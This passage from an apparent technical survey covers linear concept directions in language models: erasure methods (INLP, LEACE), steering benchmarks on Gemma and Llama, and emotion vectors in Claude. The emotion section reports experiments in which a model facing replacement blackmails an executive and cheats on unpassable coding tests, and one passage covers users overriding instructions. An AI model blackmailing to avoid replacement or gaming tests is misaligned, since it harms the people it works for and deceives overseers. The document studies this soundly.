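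*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a classifier, removes its direction from all the vectors, and repeats the process on what remains. On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds reduced gender classification accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. The number of classifiers that one can train in succession depends on which directions they remove, and the RLACE result shows that removing one well-chosen direction can be enough. The many rounds of INLP therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions.

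*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference geometrically. INLP often uses a support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on the points at the edges of the gap between the classes, so most of the data can lie deeper inside each class and have no influence on the direction.

Suppose one positive activation is at (1, 0), eight are at (1, 4) and one is at (1, 8). The negative activations are their mirror images at (−1, 0), (−1, −4) and (−1, −8). The closest points in the two classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the support vector machine returns the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves the second coordinate, which is still enough to classify 19 of the 20 activations correctly.

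The class averages are (1, 4) and (−1, −4), so the mean difference is (2, 8). Removing this direction leaves only the value of 4x − y, where x and y are the first and second coordinates. In each class, this value is 4 once, 0 eight times and −4 once, so no classifier can then tell the classes apart.

On the GloVe task, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that removing the mean difference once lowered accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. The task favours removing a single direction, because the male and female labels came from each word's position along he-minus-she. The results on biographies encoded with BERT are better evidence, because those gender labels don't come from the vectors.

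Removing fewer directions also does less damage. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after each method. The single projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43. INLP did raise the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings from 0.373 to 0.489. But removing the mean difference and then 34 random directions gave 0.478, so most of this improvement was unrelated to gender.

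The mean difference and RLACE are also related mathematically. Ravfogel and colleagues solved their minimax problem exactly for a classifier trained with squared error. In that case, the best direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the labels, which is parallel to the mean difference when there are two classes and the activations are centred. RLACE needs a long search because it uses a different loss.

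### Removing gender with the smallest change

The theorem that Marks and Tegmark cited for truth directions comes from *LEACE* (2023) by Belrose and colleagues. If the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression. The proof relies on the fact that replacing every activation with its class average can't increase a linear predictor's expected loss. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

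Many linear edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. With δ for the mean difference, μ for the average of all activations and Σ for their covariance matrix, the formula for two classes reduces to

w = Σ⁻¹δ

new x = x − δ × [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ)

The vector w points in the same direction as the one found by linear discriminant analysis. LEACE therefore uses the better classifier to measure how much to remove, but removes it along the mean difference. In the earlier two-dimensional example with correlated noise, ordinary projection along the mean difference changes an activation by an average squared distance of 2.0. LEACE changes it by 1.19, because it leaves the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second.

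Computing LEACE requires a covariance matrix and one matrix decomposition. On BERT's representations of biographies, it was around 100 times faster than RLACE, and logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance after the erasure. The gap between how well a profession classifier identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158. This supports Roger's finding that erasing a direction does not reliably remove bias.

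The choice of eraser can also change the conclusion a researcher draws from an ablation experiment. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method raised it to 3.24. That method removes the same directions by ordinary projection, without allowing for correlations or restoring the average. Removing the same number of random directions had no visible effect. A researcher with only the older method would have greatly overestimated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

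*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank two classes differently when their averages are equal, so the concept may remain readable. If the activation at (1, 8) in the earlier example is moved to (1, 4), and its mirror image to (−1, −4), removing the new mean difference makes the averages equal, but a simple threshold still classifies 18 of the 20 activations correctly. This happens because the two remaining edge points pull the averages away from where most of the data lies. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness to outliers and propose a more robust centre, the Tukey median, but it takes too long to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions.

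Non-linear classifiers are a larger problem, because the rest of a transformer is non-linear. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed the mean difference from GloVe, a small neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was no lower, at 85.0%.

### A later comparison on 29 tasks

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, ran a broader comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, covering 29 grammatical tasks, including one on gendered pronouns. Each task had 400 training and 100 test examples. They used the same one-direction swap as Roger and measured how much it increased the log odds of the other prompt's correct next word. They took the largest effect across token positions at each layer, then averaged these effects over layers.

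DAS, which trains on the model's output as CDE does, had by far the largest effect. To check how much of this effect came from the training itself, Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with arbitrary target words. In the gender task, for example, they replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". A method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect on this control. The table gives the results for the largest model.

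| Method | Effect of the swap | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 9.95 multiplies the odds by about 21,000, compared with 18 for the mean difference. But DAS could also make the model produce the arbitrary words, so it was less selective than the mean difference in this model. It also found effects in a model with random initial weights, which can't have learned any grammar. The same concern applies to CDE, because a direction fitted to the output by gradient descent may change that output by using the later layers in ways the model normally doesn't.

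In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the probe did slightly better than the mean difference, unlike in Roger's. For all but the three smallest models, they report the better of two probes with different training settings. They also trained each probe on activations from one position in the sentence, while Roger pooled activations from all positions, which may have made his probe worse.

Linear discriminant analysis barely beat a random direction. One general reason is that its direction can be nearly at right angles to the mean difference, and a swap along it then hardly moves the activation towards the other class. Having too few examples for thousands of dimensions would also explain the result in the largest model, but the method did just as badly in the smallest, whose residual stream has only 128 dimensions.

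## Llama 2 and Gemma 2: one direction judged by classification, steering and removal

Saying that a direction captures a concept can mean that projecting onto it classifies new examples correctly, that adding it to the residual stream steers the output towards the concept, or that removing it prevents a new classifier from detecting the concept. Experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 show that a direction can pass one of these tests and fail another.

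### Pleasantness in Llama 2

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, by participants in a 2023 AI safety research programme, applies all three tests to pleasantness in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each entry in the Utility dataset is a pair of short scenarios, with the more pleasant one labelled. For example, forgetting a virus-proof mask on a visit to a pet store is labelled more pleasant than forgetting it on a visit to a nursing home. The labels are relative, so the more pleasant scenario can still be unpleasant. The researchers split about 13,700 training pairs in half, computed directions from the first half and kept the second for the removal test. They tested on another 4,800 pairs.

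They put every scenario into a happiness template like the one from Zou and colleagues, and call this step crucial for separating more pleasant scenarios from less pleasant ones.

At each layer, they standardised the activations and computed a direction in six ways. Three were the mean difference, logistic regression on the differences within pairs, and the first principal component of those differences. Two more, k-means and the first principal component of the activations themselves, used no labels. The last was the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", which needs no training data. As a baseline, they averaged the results of ten random directions. They oriented every direction to point towards greater pleasantness.

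### Classification and steering

The classification test measured how often a direction ranked the two scenarios in a test pair correctly. Accuracy was highest in the later layers, where logistic regression reached about 83% and love-minus-hate about 78%. But logistic regression takes about 13,700 runs of the model, one for each scenario in the first half of the training data, while love-minus-hate takes only two.

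Random directions reached about 60% in those layers, so 60% is the baseline for comparison. Their accuracy was this high partly because the researchers flipped any direction that scored below 50%, which turns 45% into 55%. But if the differences between scenarios varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would score only about 50.5% even with this flipping, when the best direction scored 83%. The differences must therefore vary mostly along a few directions, some of which must be related to pleasantness.

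To test steering, the researchers gave the model the first part of each of 500 test scenarios and had it generate 40 more tokens twice, once adding the direction and once subtracting it. They scaled every vector to half the length of the mean difference at that layer. After "I decided to search my couch cushions", adding a direction could produce a continuation with a $20 bill, while subtracting it could produce one with crumpled receipts and a lost earring. The researchers then used a separate sentiment classifier to determine which continuation was more positive.

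Most of the directions steered successfully, and steering worked best in the middle layers. Changing the first layer's activations produced nonsense, while steering at other layers hardly affected fluency. Logistic regression, the best classifier, steered much worse than the other methods in the later layers. However, the test only records which continuation is more positive, so a slight change in tone counts as much as a complete reversal.

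The researchers suspect that logistic regression relied on correlations that help with classification but have no effect on the later layers. The tilt that cancels noise in the earlier two-dimensional example would have a similar effect. At layer 15, the logistic regression direction had a low cosine similarity with all the other directions, which were similar to one another. If its similarity with the mean difference were 0.2, a vector along it would move the activation only a fifth as far in the mean-difference direction as a mean-difference vector of the same length.

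### Removal

For the removal test, the researchers subtracted each activation's component along the direction and trained a new classifier on the result. They did this with the second half of the training pairs, which they had not used to find the direction.

| Direction removed | Effect on the new classifier |
|---|---|
| Love minus hate | None visible |
| Logistic regression | None visible |
| K-means | Lower accuracy on test pairs only |
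| First principal component of activations | Lower accuracy on test pairs only |
| First principal component of differences | Large drop |
| Mean difference | Large drop |

The love-minus-hate direction did well at classification and steering but failed completely at removal, because removal is much more sensitive to small errors in the direction. If a direction has cosine similarity c with the difference between the two class means, steering along it moves the activation c times as far along the mean difference as steering along the mean difference itself. Removing it leaves √(1 − c²) of the mean difference.

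| Cosine similarity with the mean difference | Steering effect kept | Difference left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87% |

A new classifier can use whatever difference is left, especially if the activations vary little in that direction.

Even the mean difference didn't remove everything. The new classifier did no better than chance when the researchers trained it on the pairs they had used to compute the direction, but it did better than chance when they trained it on the other half of the data. The same happened with LEACE, the erasure method from the gender experiments.

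Removal makes the class averages exactly equal only on the pairs used to compute the direction. Suppose the true difference between the averages is (10, 0), but the training pairs give (10, 1). Removing the direction (10, 1) leaves no difference in those pairs, but in new pairs it leaves a difference of about (0.1, −1). With 6,850 pairs, the error in each dimension is about 1.2% of that dimension's standard deviation. Across 4,096 independent dimensions, these errors combine to almost 0.8 standard deviations, enough for a classifier to tell the classes apart. Anyone who trains and tests the classifier on the data used for removal will therefore overestimate how much they have erased.

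The removal test measures only whether a new classifier can detect pleasantness in the edited activations. Unlike Tigges and colleagues, who studied sentiment, the researchers didn't run the model's later layers on those activations. They still interpret successful removal as evidence that the model needs the direction to understand pleasantness.

### Concepts for Gemma 2

Pleasantness is a single broad concept, and methods could rank differently on others. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts at layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (about 40% and 80% of the way through the model) and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version (about 50% and 75%). It used 500 concepts at each layer.

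The concepts came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which find directions without labelled examples. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

rebuilt x = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here z has one number per dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each entry is called a feature. The encoder matrix W_enc detects the feature, and its vector in the decoder matrix W_dec can be used for steering. Features have no names, so a language model usually labels each one after reading texts that activate it. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features. A typical label is "Terms related to apple trees".

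For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions. The test data also contained hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about riverbanks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. Generating the 144 training examples cost about $0.008 per concept, so 16,000 concepts would cost about $130.

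This design makes detection easier. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a direction may partly distinguish the two models' writing. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the best methods.

### Detection and steering scores

Wu and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

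To test steering, the researchers gave the model instructions unrelated to the concept and tried to make the concept appear in the response. GPT-4o-mini gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. For each concept, they chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

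The table gives averages over the four places.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that adds to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
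| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 were about equally good at detection, but their steering scores were very different. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both tasks. Projecting onto the direction has to pick out tokens related to the concept, and adding the direction has to make the GPT-written responses more probable.

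Prompting was the best steering method. GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt that told Gemma to mention the concept, and the researchers put this prompt before each instruction. Gemma's developers had trained it to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage.

The mean difference did no better at the later layer in either model. In the smaller model, detection was 0.948 at layer 10 and 0.946 at layer 20, while steering fell from 0.297 to 0.178. In the larger model, detection fell from 0.955 at layer 20 to 0.921 at layer 31, and steering from 0.322 to 0.158.

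High detection scores on balanced data can also overstate how well a method would monitor real text, where most concepts are rare. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that about 1% of the texts were positive, the F1 score of the mean difference fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are correct with the share of positive texts caught.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

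Better detection did not always mean better steering, and the clearest example is the choice of SAE feature. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, instead of choosing one by its label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

A detector can use anything that accompanies the concept, including GPT-4o-mini's writing style, so adding its direction may change the style without introducing the concept. Steering also requires that the later layers turn the added vector into suitable words and that the vector doesn't disrupt their other computations. In Gemma, stronger steering always made responses follow the instruction less well. At the earlier layers, the concept rating also fell beyond a certain strength.

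In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain part of the gap by distinguishing input features from output features. An input feature responds to particular words in the input, while an output feature makes particular words more likely to come next. One input feature at layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model responds to the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had little effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with an output feature at layer 22 produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair.

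To find output features, Arad and colleagues first used the unembedding to pick the 20 tokens closest to each feature's decoder vector. They then ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature amplified, and measured how probable those tokens became. This takes one forward pass per feature and no labelled examples. Features in the first half of the model were mostly input features, those in the last third were mostly output features, and those in between scored low on both measures. Very few features scored high on both.

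### Choosing better features

Discarding features with low output scores improved SAE steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report. At layer 20 of the larger model, their best filter gave a steering score of 0.546, compared with Wu and colleagues' 0.191. But when Arad and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' experiment without a filter, they got 0.293. At layer 31, their score was 0.387 without the filter and 0.470 with it. Much of the improvement over the original scores therefore came from differences between the two experiments, perhaps in the instructions or in the judge's ratings.

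The filter also drops every concept whose feature has a low output score, while the other methods had to handle all 500. The filter is useful to someone looking for features that steer well, but less so to someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept.

Other selection methods have had mixed results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by a measure called Δ Token Confidence raised steering scores in three models. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it does to the output. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, this method's steering score, averaged over different shares of concepts kept, was 23.2% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter, so the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter here.

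Poor labels may be another reason for the low SAE scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched a feature to a tag such as "baseball" if the feature was active mainly in posts with that tag, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several sites, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but less well than prompting.

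The new labels also raised the scores for prompting, so the concepts were probably easier. The judge may also have been unreliable, since Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that clearly matched the label but received a concept rating of zero. Removing the output score from their selection method made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels mattered more.

### Training a single direction to steer

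*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that one direction can steer well, despite the low score of the supervised steering vector. Its method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains a vector so that adding it makes the response with the concept more probable than the one without, and removing the activation's positive component along it makes the response without the concept more probable.

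They also retrained a vector with the older loss, which only raises the probability of responses that contain the concept. They varied the steering strength at random during training and searched more widely for good training settings.

| Model and layer | Mean difference | Supervised vector in AxBench | Older loss, new training | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.072 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
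| 2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.001 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.024 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.008 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |

Most of the improvement over the original supervised vector came from the new training procedure, and RePS added a smaller amount. Like the mean difference, both trained vectors worked better at the earlier layer of each model. Prompting still scored highest in three of the four settings. It also scored highest in the newer Gemma 3, with 1.547 against 1.269 for RePS in the 27-billion-parameter version.

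Like DAS and CDE, these methods take far more computation than the mean difference. The researchers also tried 72 combinations of settings for each method on the Gemma 2 models.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also used the vectors to keep a concept out of the output. They rewrote user requests to call for the concept, then subtracted a multiple of the vector from the activations as the model answered. Unlike the removal test in Llama 2, this test measures what the model writes, and the activations may still contain the concept. Telling the model to avoid the concept worked better, scoring 1.447 out of 2 compared with 1.100 for RePS at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model.

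The result changed when users told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In a test with 20 simple rules on the largest Gemma 3 model, a written instruction placed before the user's request scored 0.275, while subtracting the vector scored 0.734. A user's request can override a written instruction, but the vector acts on the residual stream whatever the request says.

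## Emotions in Claude and two open models: the best layer differs

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on 171 emotions, including fear, pride and nostalgia. The researchers computed a direction for each emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging activations. They used 1,200 examples per emotion, many more than AxBench used per concept. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

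### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers had Claude write one-paragraph stories about characters who experience each emotion. For every emotion, they used the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, and generated 12 stories per topic, or 205,200 in total. They told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations or dialogue.

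They then ran the model on the stories and averaged each layer's residual stream over the tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If μₑ is the average activation for emotion e, and μ is the average of all 171 such averages, the emotion's vector is

vₑ = μₑ − μ

This is a form of mean-centring. It gives almost the same result as a mean difference between one emotion and the other 170, because μ includes μₑ itself:

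vₑ = (170/171) × (μₑ − average of the other emotions)

Because the stories for every emotion cover the same topics, the topics cancel. Anything else that all the emotional stories share also cancels, so the fear vector captures how fear differs from other emotions rather than how emotional text differs from neutral text.

Projections onto these vectors sometimes varied for reasons unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components p₁, p₂ and so on that together explained half of the variance. They removed these components from every emotion vector:

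cleaned v = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

The cleaning reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but the main findings held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the vectors seemed to reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model was about to write.

### Testing for meaning instead of emotion words

A sad story may contain "tears" or "funeral" even if it never uses the word "sad", so the vectors might capture only vocabulary. To check, the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a certain dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. The researchers measured the activation at the colon just before the model's reply, where the token embedding is the same for every dose. The projection onto "afraid" rose and the projection onto "calm" fell as the dose became life-threatening,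 according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared layers, using a similar prompt with a dose of either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference in emotion at the digit that differed. In later layers, the larger dose gave a higher projection onto "terrified", and this difference was greatest at the colon.

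In early layers, the projection at an emotion word was similar whether the user reported feeling or not feeling the emotion. By the late layers, it had dropped to near zero when the user reported not feeling it. In another pair of prompts, a user's marriage was going either well or badly, and an identical sentence about an anniversary party followed. The projections for the two prompts differed mainly at the words "good" and "hard" in the early layers, but in the late layers they still differed during the sentence about the party.

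These examples agree with the GPT-2 results on negated words. They are stronger evidence for using later layers than a test on isolated emotion words would be, but each comparison uses only a few prompts.

Sofroniew and colleagues had less success with logistic regression. They trained a probe on generated dialogues to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker didn't express it. On held-out dialogues, it chose the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, while guessing would give 6.7%. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little emotion. They suspect the probe had learned quirks shared by the training and held-out dialogues.

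### Steering preferences and behaviour

To test whether the vectors affect the model's output, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and calculated an Elo rating for each activity. They then added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been equally likely to choose either activity in a pair, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

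They tested 35 vectors in this way. Vectors whose projections had correlated more strongly with the original ratings also had larger steering effects (a correlation of 0.85). The added vectors were large, half the typical length of an activation.

Much smaller vectors changed the model's behaviour in a blackmail test. The model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test. The table shows the effect of steering at 5% of the typical activation length.

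| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Adding and subtracting the vectors had opposite effects, which probably wouldn't happen if the vectors merely disrupted the model. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain the results either.

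Steering with the same two vectors also changed how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. The cheating rate rose from about 5% when the model was steered strongly away from "desperate" to 70% when it was steered strongly towards it. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

### How much the token embeddings already contain

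Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the 171 vectors with human ratings, which they had for 45 of the emotions. Each emotion's position on the vectors' first principal component had a correlation of 0.81 with its rated valence, or pleasantness. Its position on the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, which is high for excited or angry states and low for calm or sleepy ones. The researchers weren't surprised, and thought even simple word embeddings might show similar structure.

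Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested this in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 before instruction tuning, using TransformerLens, another 205,200 stories written by Claude, and the same 45 human ratings. For comparison, Hollowell applied the same averaging and cleaning to the stories' token embeddings. The layer rows in the table are averages over several layers. The sign of the arousal correlation was unstable in early layers, so the table gives only its size there.

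| Source of the vectors | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| Layers 0–11 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| Layers 12–21 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| Layers 22–26 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| Layers 27–34 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| Layers 35–40 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Layers 41–45 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

The first 22 layers did no better on valence than the embeddings. Later layers did better on both measures, with a decline at the end. With only 45 emotions, however, small differences between layers mean little. At layer 31, for example, the valence correlation was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.85.

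The embeddings can do this well because each emotion's average covers 1,200 stories, and happy and frightening stories use different words often enough for the averages to separate. Embeddings are therefore likely to do better on this measure than on the Tylenol prompts, where the meaning depends on one number in context.

The project took about 30 hours of GPU time, mostly to run the stories through the model, which the embedding baseline doesn't require.

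Hollowell also checked where the layer 31 vectors scored highest in ordinary documents. Of the 20 highest-scoring documents for each emotion, 148 across all emotions contained the emotion's name, but the name was the highest-scoring token in only nine. This is further evidence that the vectors don't simply detect emotion words. But about half of the highest-scoring tokens were numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words, compared with 66% for random directions. The vectors were better at finding emotional passages than at identifying which word expressed the emotion.

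### Opposite depth curves in Apertus and Gemma

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that the best depth for valence can be early or late in two smaller instruction-tuned models. These are Apertus-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and released training data, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both models on both sets of stories. They extracted vectors from nearly every layer and measured how strongly the first principal component correlated with human valence ratings.

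| Layer | Apertus, own stories | Apertus, Gemma's stories | Gemma, Apertus's stories | Gemma, own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 13 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
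| 40 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.18 |

In Apertus, the correlation stayed near zero for most of the first half of the model and then rose steeply. With Gemma's stories, it reached its maximum of 0.76 at layer 31, the last one measured. In Gemma, the correlation rose unevenly to 0.83 at layer 16, fell to 0.14 at layer 17, and stayed at or below about 0.21 after that.

The maxima aren't directly comparable to Claude's 0.81, though they look similar. Van der Ben and colleagues used a larger set of human ratings and report the best result across all layers, while Claude's figure comes from a layer that the researchers studying Claude used for most of their analyses.

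The Claude study's choice of layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, would work well in Apertus but badly in Gemma. In Apertus, this is layer 21, where the correlation was 0.69 or 0.57, depending on the stories. In Gemma, it is layer 28, where the correlation was 0.02 or 0.10.

Both models processed the same stories, so the stories can't explain the opposite curves. Van der Ben and colleagues have not investigated the cause, but they note that the models differ in architecture, training data and post-training. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 at two-thirds depth in six Gemma 2 models, including instruction-tuned ones, so instruction tuning alone probably doesn't cause the collapse. But that study followed the Claude method more closely, so a difference in method could also contribute.

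### Why a low correlation may not mean the concept is gone

The first principal component is the direction along which the emotion vectors vary most, which may not be valence. Suppose the 171 vectors vary along a valence direction with variance 4 and along an unrelated, orthogonal direction with variance 3. The first component then matches valence perfectly. If the second variance rises from 3 to 5 in the next layer, the first component switches to the unrelated direction and its correlation with valence falls to zero, even though valence is just as easy to read as before.

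Something like this may have happened in Gemma. Van der Ben and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how the 171 vectors are arranged at different layers. A CKA of 1 means the arrangement is the same apart from rotation and overall scale. In Gemma, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers, and it changed gradually even where the valence correlation collapsed. They conclude that the information about valence remains. This is plausible, but CKA depends mostly on the largest differences among the vectors, so it could stay high even if a smaller one disappeared.

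Hollowell's results for arousal show that a concept can be spread over several components. At layer 26 of Gemma 2, the second component correlated with arousal at only 0.41, while the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. One could test for this in Gemma-4-E4B by training a linear probe at each layer to predict valence ratings and evaluating it on held-out emotions.

A large difference unrelated to valence might also explain the low correlations in Apertus's early layers. With Apertus's own stories, the correlation stayed between 0.015 and 0.019 from layer 2 to layer 11, and the arrangement of the vectors hardly changed. An early layer may have added a large component that stayed in the residual stream and outweighed valence.

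The smaller datasets make differences unrelated to emotion more likely. Nine stories can cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so the effects of topic don't cancel as they did in the Claude study. If individual stories vary equally in both studies, the expected squared error of an average over nine stories is about 133 times that of an average over 1,200.

The choice of stories affected how strongly each model's second component correlated with arousal. With Apertus's stories, the correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model, but with Gemma's stories it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories varied more in intensity, but they haven't tested this.

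The results for Apertus and Gemma 2 support using later layers, but those for Gemma-4-E4B are a reason to check first, especially when finding directions with principal components. A researcher with labels could instead use the mean difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, as long as the two groups don't also differ in the unrelated property. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer either model, so the best layer for changing the output could be different.

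## Seventeen concepts in 29 models: how directions change with depth

The best layers for valence were late in Apertus but early in Gemma-4-E4B, and two models are too few to tell which pattern is more common. James Henry measured 17 concepts in each of 29 models. In *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), he defines a score for how far apart positive and negative examples lie at each layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), he follows each concept's direction from layer to layer and tests which layers give the best directions.

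Both papers are preprints by one independent author and have not been peer reviewed. Henry posted them in May 2026 and revised them in August, when he withdrew several claims and corrected one control experiment, which reversed its conclusion. None of the seven predictions he had published before the main analysis was confirmed. He has released the code and activations.

The models have 70 million to 14 billion parameters and come from eight families, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The concepts range from negation and plurality to sarcasm, deception and the severity of a threat. For almost every concept, Henry used 250 pairs of passages. The two passages in each pair were on the same topic, but only one expressed the concept. Fourteen language models wrote the passages. He computed the mean-difference direction at every layer from the activations at each passage's last token.

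Human raters judged most of the pairs suitable, but three concepts had weaker data. For moral valence, the negative passages were morally bad instead of neutral, so the direction separates good from bad and doesn't show whether a text makes a moral judgement. Henry also left out the token embeddings, so his results compare the layers with one another but can't show how much any layer improves on the embedding.

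### The separation score

At a given layer, let V₊ be the variance of the positive activations, added up over all dimensions, and V₋ the same for the negative ones. The separation score is

S = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((V₊ + V₋)/2)

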